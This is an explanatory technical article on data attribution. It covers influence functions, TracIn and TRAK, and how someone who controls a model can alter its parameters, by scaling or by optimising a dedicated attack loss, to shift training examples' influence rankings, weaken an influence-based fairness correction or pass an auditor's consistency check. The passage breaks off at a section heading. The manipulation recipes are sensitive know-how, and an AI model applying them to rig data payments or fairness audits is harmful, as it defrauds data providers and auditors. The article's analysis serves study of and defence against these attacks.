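# Changing a model to shift its training-data influence scores while its predictions stay the same

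## What are influence scores, and why would anyone alter a model to change them?

An influence score estimates how much one training example affects a machine-learning model's behaviour on some other input. The study of these scores is called data attribution, and a method that computes them is called an estimator. Engineers use the scores to find mislabelled examples, trace a model's errors to the data behind them, and pick data for further training. Some people have also proposed paying data suppliers according to their data's scores.

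The estimators that are practical for large models use the trained model, so whoever controls the model controls one of the inputs to the calculation. That person could leave the data alone and supply a slightly different model that makes much the same predictions, and someone else computing the scores honestly would still get different results. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) tested this on linear classifiers, in what appears to be the only direct experiment so far. The conference version, *Influence Attributions can be Systematically Altered by Model Manipulation* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2026), states the claim in terms of small changes to the model.

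### Leaving one example out

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each possible label. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a list of numbers usually written $\theta$. The loss $L(z,\theta)$ on an example $z$ grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label of $z$. Training is a search for the $\theta$ that minimizes the average loss over the training set.

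Did a particular training example $z$ matter for a particular test example? The direct way to find out is to delete $z$, train again on the rest, and compare the two models on the test example:

$$L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta_{-z})-L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ denotes the parameters learned from the full training set and $\hat\theta_{-z}$ those learned without $z$. A positive difference means the model does worse without $z$, so $z$ helped. Leave-one-out retraining measures this difference, which is the natural standard for judging any influence score. Koh and Liang (2017) set out to approximate it in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

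This yardstick takes a lot of computation. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, has 50,000 training images, so a complete set of leave-one-out scores would take 50,000 more training runs. The runs are also noisy. As Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) point out in *TRAK*, training twice on the same data with different random seeds can give models that behave quite differently, and the effect of one image in 50,000 can easily be smaller than that difference.

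Estimators avoid retraining by applying calculus to an existing model. The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Ordinary training lowers the loss by moving the parameters in small steps against the gradient. The Hessian is the table of the loss's second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes as the parameters change, and therefore how sharply the loss curves in each direction. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved partway through training.

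### Influence functions

Koh and Liang took the influence function from robust statistics, where it goes back to the 1970s. Instead of deleting the example $z$, give it a little extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training loss and ask where the minimum moves. At the old minimum the average gradient over the training set is zero. The extra weight adds a push of $\epsilon\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$, and the parameters shift until the curvature of the loss balances that push. To first order, the shift is $-\epsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$, where $H$ is the Hessian of the average training loss. Multiply the shift by the gradient of the test loss, divide by $\epsilon$, and the result is the influence score:

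$$\mathcal I(z,z_{\text{test}})=-\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Deleting $z$ from a set of $n$ examples is equivalent to changing its weight by $-1/n$, so the predicted leave-one-out difference is $-\mathcal I/n$. For a whole test set, Yadav and colleagues sum the scores over its examples.

As a toy example, suppose a model is a single number $\theta$ that guesses a quantity, with loss $\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$, and the training data are 1, 2, 3 and 6. Training sets $\theta$ to the mean, 3. For a test value of 2, the test gradient is $3-2=1$, the gradient at the training example 6 is $3-6=-3$, and the Hessian is 1, so the 6 has an influence of $+3$. The formula predicts that deleting it changes the test loss by $-0.75$. Actually deleting it moves the mean to 2 and the test loss from 0.5 to 0, a change of $-0.5$. The prediction has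 the right sign but is too large, because the formula assumes a tiny change in weight and removing one of four examples is a big change.

With realistic amounts of data, the approximation can be very good. Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression (a linear classifier that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into probabilities) on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. They took the 500 training images with the largest scores for one misclassified test image and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted and actual changes matched closely. They also tested a small convolutional network, with 2,616 parameters, that had not finished converging. The predicted and actual changes for its 100 most influential images still had a correlation of 0.86.

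The derivation assumes that the loss curves upward in every direction, but a neural network's loss is usually flat in some directions and curves down in others. This causes problems when inverting the Hessian, because a direction with curvature $h$ enters the score with a factor $1/h$, which grows without bound as $h$ approaches zero. The remedy is damping, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of the Hessian before inverting it, so that the factor becomes $1/(h+\lambda)$. Koh and Liang used $\lambda=0.01$ for their network. At that value, a direction with curvature 0.001 contributes a factor of about 91 instead of 1,000, while a direction with curvature 1 barely changes. Whoever computes the scores has to choose $\lambda$, and that choice determines how much the flat directions count.

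Another assumption matters more for manipulation. The derivation assumes that the average gradient is zero at $\hat\theta$, because $\hat\theta$ minimises the training loss. But all of the formula's factors depend on $\theta$, and anyone can evaluate it at any parameters, including ones that no honest training run would have produced. In the toy case, evaluating the formula at $\theta=1.9$ instead of 3 changes the influence of the 6 to $-0.41$, which makes a harmful example look helpful. This value is a correct evaluation of the formula, but it no longer indicates what would happen if one deleted the 6 and retrained.

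The toy model's prediction also changes, from 3 to 1.9, which anybody would notice. A model with thousands or millions of parameters can be changed in far more ways that have little visible effect on its predictions.

### TracIn and TRAK

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu, Kale and Sundararajan, 2020) introduced TracIn, which uses the course of training instead of the Hessian. Suppose that training processes one example at a time. Each step on an example $z$ slightly raises or lowers the loss on the test example, and the ideal TracIn score of $z$ is the total reduction over all the steps that used $z$. The ideal scores of all the training examples add up to exactly the fall in test loss from the beginning of training to the end.

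Tracking every step is impractical, so the usable version makes two approximations. For a small step, the fall in test loss is roughly the learning rate (the step size) times the dot product of the test gradient and the training gradient. And instead of visiting every step, one uses only the saved checkpoints $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$, with learning rates $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_K$:

$$\text{TracIn}(z,z_{\text{test}})=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\eta_i\,\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}},\theta_i)\cdot\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta_i)$$

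The score is large when the two examples repeatedly pull the parameters in the same direction. It also depends on which checkpoints one saves. When Liu and colleagues used TracIn to look for deliberately mislabelled CIFAR-10 images, they got more deer and frogs from an early checkpoint and more trucks from a later one, probably because the network learns different classes at different times.

TRAK is the most elaborate of the three estimators. Park and colleagues built it for deep networks, where the original influence functions often predict the results of retraining badly. TRAK replaces the network with a linear model that behaves like it near the final parameters $\theta^\star$, then applies an existing attribution formula for logistic regression.

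1. Choose an output $f(z;\theta)$, typically the log-odds of the correct label, and approximate it by a straight line in $\theta$ around $\theta^\star$. In this approximation the network is a logistic regression whose input features are the gradients $\nabla_\theta f(z;\theta^\star)$.
2. These features have as many dimensions as the network has parameters, often millions. Multiply them by a random matrix $P$ to get a much shorter vector $\phi(z)=P^{\top}\nabla_\theta f(z;\theta^\star)$. Random projection of this kind approximately preserves dot products, which are all that the later steps need.
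3. Stack the short vectors of all $n$ training examples as the rows of a matrix $\Phi$, and compute the scores of all training examples at once:

$$\tau(z_{\text{test}})=\phi(z_{\text{test}})^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^{\top}Q$$

4. Repeat this for several models, each trained on a different random part of the data, and average. (Strictly, one averages $Q$ and the rest of the expression separately and then multiplies the averages.)
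5. Set small scores to zero, on the grounds that most training examples have nothing to do with a given test example.

$Q$ is a diagonal matrix whose entry for example $i$ is $1-p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. An example that the model already gets right with near certainty therefore gets almost no weight. For a single training example $z_i$, step 3 gives $\phi(z_{\text{test}})^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z_i)(1-p_i)$. This resembles the influence function, with a test gradient on the left, a training gradient on the right, and between them the inverse of a matrix that summarises the whole training set. That matrix, $\Phi^{\top}\Phi$, comes from a kernel and takes the place of the Hessian in the older formula.

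Park and colleagues tested the result by retraining models on random subsets of the data and checking whether the scores, summed over each subset, ranked the outcomes correctly. TRAK did about as well as methods that train thousands of models, with less than a hundredth of the computation on average.

Influence scores are still not reliable in general. Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK remain standard points of comparison for language models, but Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found that all three fell short on a test with known answers. They trained a language model on invented facts and used each estimator to find the documents that stated a given fact. TRAK recovered about 90% of the right documents when there was one per fact, but less than 10% when there were fifty. The scores also depend on when in training they are measured.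 Lee, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, predicted that the influence of one example on another can rise, fall and even change sign during ordinary training, and confirmed this in a toy model.

So deep networks often have no "true" score to measure a manipulation against. The practical comparison is between the honest model, which ordinary training produces, and the manipulated model, which somebody has altered to change the scores. It also follows that someone who only chooses which honest checkpoint to submit may already have some control over the ranking.

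### Which sign means "valuable"?

The sign of an influence score causes confusion because papers use different conventions. In Koh and Liang's formula, a positive score means that giving the example more weight raises the test loss, so the example is harmful. (The 6 in the toy case has a score of $+3$ and pulls the guess away from the test value.) To find the most helpful examples, Koh and Liang look for the most negative scores. TracIn uses the opposite convention. It gives positive scores to examples that reduce the test loss, which Liu and colleagues call proponents, and negative scores to those that raise it, which they call opponents. A positive score also means helpful in TRAK. Yu and colleagues drop the minus sign from the influence function itself, so that a positive score means a fall in loss.

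Yadav and colleagues copy Koh and Liang's formula with its minus sign, then rank the training examples in decreasing order and treat those at the top as the most valuable. A payment scheme that followed this literally would reward the most harmful examples. The minus sign is probably a slip of notation, since the scoring algorithm in their appendix omits it, which puts the most helpful examples at the top.

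The sign of the scores doesn't affect whether manipulation is possible. A manipulator searches for parameters that move one example's score relative to the others. Flipping the sign of every score reverses the ranking, but the manipulator can search in the opposite direction by negating the objective. The success rate may differ, since pushing examples to one end of a ranking could be easier than pushing them to the other.

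### Who would do this, and what they can touch

Payment for data is the clearest motive. *Computational Copyright* (2023) argues for royalties in generative music because a one-off licence fee doesn't give musicians the recurring income that stabilised the digital music business. Royalties require some way to trace a generated song back to the training tracks that shaped it. *Position: Enabling Fair Revenue Sharing for Data Providers in GenAI Systems* extends the argument to generative AI in general and proposes tying pay to each provider's measurable contribution to the outputs. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, list other decisions that might depend on attribution, such as how a consortium of hospitals divides reimbursement, or which suppliers a marketplace for models admits or removes. These are proposals and scenarios,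 and none describes an existing scheme that pays people based on influence scores.

The payment rule affects the incentive to manipulate scores. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses a rule that pays a fixed sum, for each test input, to only the top-k training examples (the k examples with the highest scores). Excluding the rest is sensible because small scores are the least trustworthy. But if k is 10, the tenth-ranked example earns as much as the first and the eleventh earns nothing, so a tiny change in score can be worth a full payment. A proportional royalty has no such cutoff, and every increase in score raises the payment a little.

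Yadav and colleagues describe a situation with two parties. A data provider supplies the training examples, which may come from many separate vendors. An influence calculator trains a model on them, computes the scores against a test set, and passes on both the model and the ranking. The influence calculator cheats, perhaps working with one of the vendors, by changing only the model. It leaves the training data and test set as they were and computes the scores correctly. It replaces $\theta^\star$, the model ordinary training would give, with some $\theta'$ that has similar accuracy but puts the target example (the one whose score or rank the manipulator wants to change) in the desired position.

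A vendor and whoever calculates the influence scores might alter the model instead of improving the data because, as Yadav and colleagues observe, good data are hard to collect and some data cannot change at all. A hospital's DNA records, for example, are fixed. If altering the model raises the scores, the vendor can earn more from the same data.

A company could also profit without colluding with anyone. If it trains a model partly on its own data and partly on other people's, it could raise its own data's scores at the expense of the rest. A company that owes royalties could try to push outside contributors just below the cut-off. Yadav and colleagues also consider a manipulator with a non-financial motive, who wants to make a later model less fair.

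According to the paper, a dishonest calculator has reason to alter the model, even though typing in the desired scores would be less work, because made-up scores are easier to catch. Correctly computed influence scores satisfy a fixed algebraic relation across test inputs, and an auditor who can submit their own test inputs can check it. Scores from an altered model pass this check because they really are the formula's output at the disclosed parameters.

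This threat model assumes that the manipulator can see and set every parameter, has the training data, and knows the estimator and the test set in advance. These assumptions would be far-fetched for an outside attacker, but they normally hold for a company that trains its own model and does its own attribution. Data vendors typically see only the model and a list of scores, not the training run.

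In most published attacks on attribution, a data contributor without access to the model's parameters alters or adds examples instead of changing the model. Wang and colleagues add imperceptible changes to contributed data. Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025), in *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, craft inputs that receive high memorisation scores. In Gao and colleagues' attack, one participant in distributed training mixes in synthetic examples.

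### How much of the model's behaviour stays the same

This section distinguishes four readings of "the predictions don't change," from loosest to strictest, because a manipulation that is easy under a loose reading may be impossible under a strict one.

| Level | What the honest and manipulated models share | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Same accuracy | The share of correct answers on a test set, exactly or within a stated margin | Which inputs each model gets wrong |
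| Same labels | The most probable label for each input under comparison | The probability behind each label |
| Same probabilities on given inputs | Every probability, on a particular list of inputs | Everything off the list |
| Same output on every input | The entire function from inputs to outputs | The parameters |

In their main experiments, Yadav and colleagues count a manipulated model as similar to the honest one if its accuracy is within 3 percentage points, but this doesn't guarantee that the two models make similar predictions. On CIFAR-10, they measured accuracy on 5,000 of the 10,000 test images. The honest model got 89.8% right, making about 510 errors, so a manipulated model could make about 660 and still count as similar. If none of those errors overlapped, the models would disagree on 1,170 of the 5,000 images, nearly a quarter. The errors of real models will overlap a good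 deal more, but a customer who kept the honest model's answers to individual images could spot differences that don't show up in overall accuracy.

Requiring the same labels rules this out but still lets the probabilities differ. Both models may label a photograph a cat, one with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.95. That gap matters for attribution because the estimators multiply loss gradients together, and those gradients depend on the probabilities. A person can detect the change from the probabilities but not from the labels alone.

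The third level requires the same probabilities on a given list of inputs. Somebody could verify this with a fixed set of queries and a record of the honest model's outputs. The requirement gets stricter as the list grows, from ten inputs, which constrain a large network very little, to ten million, which constrain it a lot. Even then, the two models may give different probabilities on an input outside the list.

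The strictest level requires the same output on every input. Even then, a manipulator can alter many neural networks, because different parameters can define exactly the same function. For example, some units pass positive signals through unchanged and block negative ones. Doubling all the weights that lead into such a unit and halving all the weights that lead out of it is a form of rescaling, and it leaves the network's output unchanged on every input. Nobody can distinguish the two versions by querying the model, but the gradients with respect to the weights on either side of the unit differ.

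## How can a linear model's influence scores change while its labels stay the same?

Multiplying all the weights of a logistic regression, and its intercept if it has one, by the same positive number changes its influence scores but none of its labels. The label depends only on whether the weighted sum of the features, plus any intercept, is positive or negative. Scaling everything to a tenth shrinks that total to a tenth but doesn't change its sign. The original and manipulated models therefore give the same label to every input and have the same accuracy on any test set.

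Yadav and colleagues used this scaling to interfere with a procedure for making classifiers fairer. The scaling changes the influence scores by changing the model's probabilities, whereas rescaling a network leaves its output unchanged.

### Two training examples that swap places

Suppose a model has one feature $x$, one weight $w$ and no constant term. Each label $y$ is either $1$ or $-1$, and we let $m=yx$. The model gives the correct label the probability $\sigma(wm)$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If $w$ is positive, the model labels an example correctly when $m$ is positive, and it is more confident when $m$ is larger.

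The loss is $-\log\sigma(wm)$, and its gradient is $-m\,\sigma(-wm)$. The influence function's other two factors, the test gradient and the Hessian (a single number here), are the same for every training example. They don't affect the order, so the size of an example's influence is proportional to

$$m\,\sigma(-wm)$$

We can compare the original weight of 1 with a manipulated weight of 0.1 on two correctly classified training examples, one with $m=1$ and one with $m=3$.

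| Weight | Probability of correct label, $m=1$ | Probability of correct label, $m=3$ | Relative influence, $m=1$ | Relative influence, $m=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.953 | 0.269 | 0.142 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.574 | 0.475 | 1.277 |

The example with $m=1$ has nearly twice the influence of the other at weight 1, but little more than a third of the other's influence at weight 0.1. Both training examples are helpful for a correctly classified test example, so the scaling changes which one counts as more valuable.

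The formula multiplies two opposing factors. The factor $m$ is the size of the feature, and a larger feature gives an example more leverage over the weight. The factor $\sigma(-wm)$ is the probability of the wrong label, which shrinks as the model becomes more confident, like the factor $1-p_i$ in TRAK. At weight 1 the model is 95% sure of the second example, which outweighs that example's advantage in leverage. At weight 0.1 the model is unsure of both examples, so the second example's greater leverage gives it the larger value. The order switches at $w=\ln 2\approx 0.69$, where both values equal one third, so cutting the weight by 31% would have been enough here.

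Training on only these two examples without a penalty would not stop at weight 1, because the model classifies both examples correctly and a larger weight always lowers the loss. Adding a penalty of about $0.103\,w^2$ to the average loss makes 1 the best weight. The penalty changes the Hessian equally for both examples, so the comparison in the table still holds. Moving the weight from 1 to 0.1 raises the average training loss, excluding the penalty, from 0.18 to 0.60.

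The change in probabilities could also affect decisions, because the labels stay the same only if the cut-off is a probability of one half. A lender that approves applicants above 0.8 would accept the second example under the original model and refuse it under the manipulated one. A changed scale isn't suspicious in itself, because engineers often divide a classifier's totals by a constant to make its probabilities match how often it is right, a technique known as temperature scaling.

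### What scaling can and cannot achieve

With many features the Hessian no longer cancels out, but the two extremes are still easy to work out. As the constant approaches zero, every probability approaches one half. The gradient at a training example with features $x$ and label $y$ approaches $-yx/2$, the Hessian approaches a quarter of $S=\frac1n\sum_i x_i x_i^{\top}$, and the influence score approaches

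$$-\,y_{\text{test}}\,y\;x_{\text{test}}^{\top}S^{-1}x$$

This expression doesn't contain the weights, so quite different models, if shrunk far enough, end up with the same scores, which depend only on the data. Damping changes the matrix in the middle but doesn't reintroduce the weights. The table shows the scores approaching this limit, since at weight 0.1 the ratio between the two influences is 2.7, close to the ratio of 3 between the features.

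As the scaling constant grows, the gradients of correctly classified examples fall towards zero, while those of misclassified examples stay large. The curvature of the loss also falls towards zero, so the scores increasingly depend on the penalty or damping in the Hessian. If that penalty or damping is fixed, the misclassified examples end up with nearly all the influence.

Scaling gives a manipulator only one number to adjust. Changing it produces a range of rankings, which may not include one that favours a particular vendor's example. Raising a chosen example's rank generally requires changing the weights by different amounts, which takes an optimisation. Scaling is more useful to someone who wants the scores to be wrong but has no particular example to promote.

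### Exactly fixed probabilities leave no room

A manipulator cannot change a linear model's influence scores while keeping its probabilities, as well as its labels, exactly the same on the training and test inputs. This follows from the formula for influence functions and holds for any number of classes.

A linear softmax model keeps one list of weights per class. It computes a total for each class, and the softmax function turns the totals into probabilities that add up to 1. Let $W$ be the matrix with one row of weights per class, $p$ the model's probabilities for an input $x$, and $y$ the correct label, written as a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. The gradient of the loss is

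$$\nabla_W L=(p-y)\,x^{\top}$$

or, as a single long list, $(p-y)\otimes x$. The symbol $\otimes$ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry on its left by everything on its right. Differentiating again and averaging over the training set gives the Hessian:

$$H=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\operatorname{diag}(p_i)-p_i p_i^{\top}\right)\otimes x_i x_i^{\top}$$

The influence score of a training example on a test example is then

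$$\mathcal I=-\left[(p_{\text{test}}-y_{\text{test}})\otimes x_{\text{test}}\right]^{\top}H^{-1}\left[(p-y)\otimes x\right]$$

$W$ affects this expression only through the probabilities, since the features and labels are data that the manipulator may not change. Two models with identical probabilities on all the training and test inputs therefore have identical influence scores. Matching the probabilities on the target example alone isn't enough, because the Hessian averages over the whole training set. Damping makes no difference, because it adds the same constant for both models. The result holds provided that the gradient comes from the example's own loss, without any penalty on the weights, since a penalty would make the expression depend on $W$ directly.

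A linear softmax model's parameters can change a lot without changing its output on any input. Adding the same list of numbers to every class's weights shifts all the totals for an input by the same amount, and the softmax cancels the shift. By the derivation, the influence scores stay the same too, so this kind of change is useless to a manipulator.

It also takes few inputs to determine a linear model's predictions. The logarithm of the ratio between two classes' probabilities is a linear function of the features, so two linear models that give the same probabilities on enough independent inputs give the same probabilities on every input. The image classifiers of Yadav and colleagues use 2,048 features per image, so 2,049 suitable images would be enough, counting one for a constant term.

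The linear part of those image classifiers takes its features $x$ from a pretrained network, ResNet50, which stays fixed. The derivation depends on this, so it doesn't apply if a manipulator can also alter ResNet50 and thereby change $x$. It also doesn't cover probabilities that match only approximately, because the scores can then change somewhat.

### Correcting unfairness with influence scores

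For scaling to be worthwhile, somebody has to use the scores for a purpose where arbitrary changes do damage. Yadav and colleagues chose fairness. Suppose a lender approves 70% of applicants over 30 and 60% of younger ones. The difference, 10 percentage points, is the demographic parity gap. Formally, for a predicted label $\hat y$ and a sensitive attribute $a$ that divides people into two groups, it is

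$$\left|\Pr(\hat y=1\mid a=0)-\Pr(\hat y=1\mid a=1)\right|$$

A larger gap counts as less fair. This is one of several definitions of fairness, and it is disputable because it requires equal rates of positive predictions even when the groups' actual rates differ.

Li and Liu (2022), in *Achieving Fairness at No Utility Cost via Data Reweighing with Influence*, proposed to reduce such gaps by giving some training examples less weight. Their hypothesis is that part of the unfairness comes from bad labels. Prejudice may have led people to label unqualified members of one group as qualified and qualified members of the other as unqualified. Influence scores can help find these examples, in four steps:

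1. Train an ordinary classifier, the base model, on the original data.
2. For each training example $z_i$, use the base model to estimate how removing it would change the fairness gap and the loss on a separate validation set. Call these predicted changes $\mathcal I_{\text{fair}}(z_i)$ and $\mathcal I_{\text{util}}(z_i)$.
3. Choose how much weight $w_i$ to take away from each example, from 0 (leave it alone) to 1 (delete it).
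4. Train a new classifier, the downstream model, on the reweighted data.

Step 3 is a linear programme, which means minimising a weighted sum under constraints that are also weighted sums:

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_i w_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i w_i\,\mathcal I_{\text{fair}}(z_i)=-f_{\text{fair}},\quad \sum_i w_i\,\mathcal I_{\text{util}}(z_i)\le 0,\quad 0\le w_i\le 1$$

Here $f_{\text{fair}}$ is the base model's gap on the validation set. The first constraint requires the predicted changes to close the gap, and the second requires the predicted loss not to rise. The programme's solution removes as little weight as possible while satisfying both constraints.

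The predictions are imperfect, especially when many examples lose weight together, so Li and Liu add two settings, which they tune on the validation set. The first, $\beta$, relaxes the fairness target, so the programme has to close only a share $1-\beta$ of the gap. The second, $\gamma$, requires some predicted improvement in the loss. In most of their tests, the downstream model was fairer than the base model and about as accurate or slightly more accurate. A later paper, *IFFair* (2025), reweights examples to reduce the difference in influence between groups and reports experiments on two networks and seven datasets.

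### How scaling gets into the correction

The manipulator in this scenario supplies the base model and multiplies its weights by a constant. Everyone else follows the procedure honestly. The manipulator might be a company that has to run a fairness correction but would rather not change its decisions, which is a more ordinary motive than wanting unfairness for its own sake.

Keeping only the labels fixed hides the change to a model poorly for most purposes, as the lender with a cut-off of 0.8 shows. It works better here because the base model is an intermediate product, so no customer receives its probabilities, and a reviewer who checks only its accuracy will find nothing wrong.

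Yadav and colleagues point to the change in $\mathcal I_{\text{util}}$, but in Li and Liu's algorithm $\mathcal I_{\text{fair}}$ and $f_{\text{fair}}$ also come from the base model. $f_{\text{fair}}$ may matter a lot. The share of people who get a positive label jumps as the parameters change, so it has no useful gradient. The programme therefore needs a smooth substitute, the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities. Unlike the labels, those probabilities depend on the scale.

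Suppose everyone in one group has a total of 1 and everyone in the other has a total of $-1$. The model labels everyone in the first group positive and everyone in the second negative, so the demographic parity gap is 100 points. The average probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269, so the smooth gap is 0.46. Multiplying the weights by 0.1 leaves the labels and the demographic parity gap unchanged, but the average probabilities become 0.525 and 0.475, and the smooth gap falls to 0.05.

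The programme now has about a ninth as much unfairness to remove. Unlike that unfairness, the fairness scores of individual examples approach fixed nonzero values as the constant approaches zero. The programme can therefore meet its target by taking weight from far fewer examples, so the correction is likely to be too weak.

Scaling up could cause the opposite problem. The smooth gap approaches the true one, but its gradient approaches zero except for people near the decision boundary. With a substantial penalty in the Hessian, removing any single example then seems to do almost nothing for fairness, and there may be no set of weights that meets the constraints. Li and Liu's fallback for such cases reduces the gap as far as possible while limiting the total weight removed.

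Scaling also breaks a theoretical guarantee. Li and Liu prove that, under the assumptions of influence functions, some reweighting improves predicted fairness without raising predicted loss. The proof relies on the training gradients summing to zero at the base model. They generally don't at a scaled model, so the guarantee no longer holds, although a good reweighting may still exist. All of these mechanisms follow from the formulas, but the experiment measured only the pipeline's final result.

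### The experiment

For each of three standard datasets, Yadav and colleagues trained a logistic regression with a penalty on the squared weights. They then multiplied the model's weights by various constants and passed each version to the reweighting procedure.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Groups | Share with a positive label | Training / validation / test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
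| Adult | Whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year | Men / women | 31.2% / 11.3% | 22,622 / 7,540 / 15,060 |
| Compas | Whether a defendant is rearrested within two years | White / non-white | 60.9% / 51.8% | 3,700 / 1,234 / 1,233 |
| German Credit | Whether a person is a good or bad credit risk | Divided at age 30 | 74.2% / 64.3% | 600 / 200 / 200 |

The influence scores came from the validation set, and the final measurements came from held-out test data. On all three datasets, scaling the base model produced a downstream model with a larger demographic parity gap than the honest procedure did, at similar accuracy. The largest difference was 16%, presumably in percentage points, since the gap is itself a difference between percentages.

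The two downstream models make different predictions for some people. If the groups are equal in size, a 16-point increase in the gap means that at least 8% of people get a different label. Scaling the base model leaves its labels unchanged, but the downstream models share only similar accuracy, the loosest of the four levels.

The 16% is relative to a model corrected without manipulation, so some or all of it could be the lost benefit of that correction. Comparing both models with a classifier trained on the original weights would show whether scaling only cancels the correction or leaves the model worse than no correction would.

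### Choosing the best constant

The gap didn't rise steadily with the scaling constant. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to the number of steps in the pipeline, including what they call a non-convex optimisation to find the weights. The claim of non-convexity seems wrong, because Li and Liu's problem is a linear programme, which is convex. Random variation in training is also an unlikely cause, since Li and Liu saw none with logistic regression. The gap could jump when the method switches to its fallback because the main programme has no solution. Or reweighting methods in general might be unstable, a problem noted in the survey *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020).

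Yadav and colleagues argue that an uneven trend hardly matters to an attacker, who needs only one constant that works. That's true, but the attacker still has to find that constant. With no smooth trend to follow, the natural way to find it is to run the whole pipeline for many constants and compare the results. Someone with the training data, the validation set and the settings could do this.

The attacker would have to choose the constant without seeing the test data, though. The 16% is the largest difference on the test data across three datasets and a range of constants, and such a maximum tends to be inflated by chance. German Credit has only 200 test examples. With 100 people in each group and positive rates around 70%, the standard error of a measured gap is about 6.5 points, against less than 1 point for Adult. Both downstream models are tested on the same people, which should remove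 some of the noise from the comparison. Choosing the constant on the validation set and reporting the test-set gap for that constant alone would give a fairer estimate of the attacker's success.

Yadav and colleagues kept the values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ that Li and Liu had tuned for ordinary base models, which gave the honest side of the experiment less freedom than it would have in practice. Somebody following the full procedure would retune both values on the validation set with the scaled model, and might then notice that the correction was failing. On Adult, $\beta$ was 0.8, so the programme was set to close only a fifth of the smooth gap. Setting $\beta$ to zero would raise the target fivefold, to the whole gap. That could undo part of the damage from a moderate reduction in scale, but it couldn't fully make up for a smooth gap that had shrunk to a ninth of its original size.

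## How is a model optimised to raise a chosen training example?

Moving one vendor's photograph from 30,000th place to the top of a ranking usually takes more than scaling. Yadav and colleagues find the necessary weight changes by gradient descent, the usual training method. They replace the training loss with one that measures how far the target example's influence score falls below the scores of the examples ranked above it, and they search only among models close to the original model. Each step requires the derivative of an influence score, which is hard to compute in a reasonable amount of memory because the score contains an inverse Hessian.

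### The attack loss

Let $\theta^\star$ be the honest model's parameters and $\theta'$ those of a candidate for the manipulated model. The problem is

$$\min_{\theta'}\ \ell_{\text{attack}}(\theta')\quad\text{subject to}\quad\operatorname{dist}(\theta^\star,\theta')\le C$$

The constant $C$ is the manipulation radius, the largest distance in parameter space allowed between the two models. The candidates within this distance form a ball around the honest model. The attack loss is

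$$\ell_{\text{attack}}(\theta')=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{z\in S}\mathcal I(z)\;-\;\mathcal I(z_{\text{target}})$$

Here $\mathcal I(z)$ is the influence of $z$ on the whole test set under $\theta'$, with the sign chosen so that a higher score means a more helpful example. The set $S$ contains every training example that currently scores higher than the target.

Suppose the target example has a score of 2 and three others have scores of 5, 4 and 1. $S$ contains the examples with scores of 5 and 4, which average 4.5, so the loss is 2.5. Gradient descent can lower the loss by raising the target's score or by lowering the scores of the examples in $S$. The example with a score of 1 doesn't affect the loss.

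Maximising the target example's score alone may not raise its rank, because all the scores share two factors, the test gradient and the inverse Hessian, so a change to the model tends to move them together. If the model gets worse on the test set, for example, its test gradients usually get longer. Tripling them turns scores of 2, 5, 4 and 1 into 6, 15, 12 and 3, so the target example's score rises from 2 to 6 but stays in third place. Minimising the attack loss avoids this mistake, because tripling the gradients raises that loss from 2.5 to 7.5. Yadav and colleagues also tried the simpler objective of maximising the target's score alone, which succeeded less often.

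They also tried lowering only the examples in the top-k, but the search easily got stuck in local minima, where every small change makes the loss worse although a larger one might improve it. This is probably because the top ten are a tiny fraction of the examples ranked above the one in 30,000th place, and when those ten fall, others replace them.

Another shortcut, which Yadav and colleagues use as a baseline, is to train the model again with extra weight on the target example. This usually lowers the example's score, because the model becomes more confident about it and the example's gradient shrinks.

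The attack loss is an imperfect measure of rank. Multiplying all four scores by 0.1 cuts the loss from 2.5 to 0.25 without changing the order, so descent can lower the loss just by shrinking the scores. The loss can also jump when the ranking improves. With the target example at 2 and two rivals at 5 and 2.1, the loss is 1.55, but once the target overtakes the weaker rival, only the 5 is left in $S$ and the loss is about 3. Rank is therefore the better measure of a run, and Yadav and colleagues select runs by whether the target reached the top-k. The loss doesn't include $k$, and the goal is always first place. If the target reaches first place, $S$ is empty and its average is undefined, so a program needs a separate rule for that case, such as stopping.

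A vendor will usually own more than one example. Yadav and colleagues handle several targets by adding up their attack losses and looking for one model that makes the sum small. They call this repeated use of the single-target attack, and their summary on UCSD ML (2024), a machine-learning blog at the University of California, San Diego, suggests reapplying the attack to different samples. But running the attack on one target after another would be a different procedure, because a later run could undo the effect of an earlier one.

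Minimising the sum avoids this, but the targets can still interfere with each other. A target that ranks above another belongs to the other's $S$, so one term of the sum raises the higher target's score and another lowers it. If $S$ has 20,000 members, the downward weight is only a 20,000th of the upward one, but near the top of the ranking, where $S$ may have two or three members, it is a half or a third.

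### Why ordinary backpropagation runs out of memory

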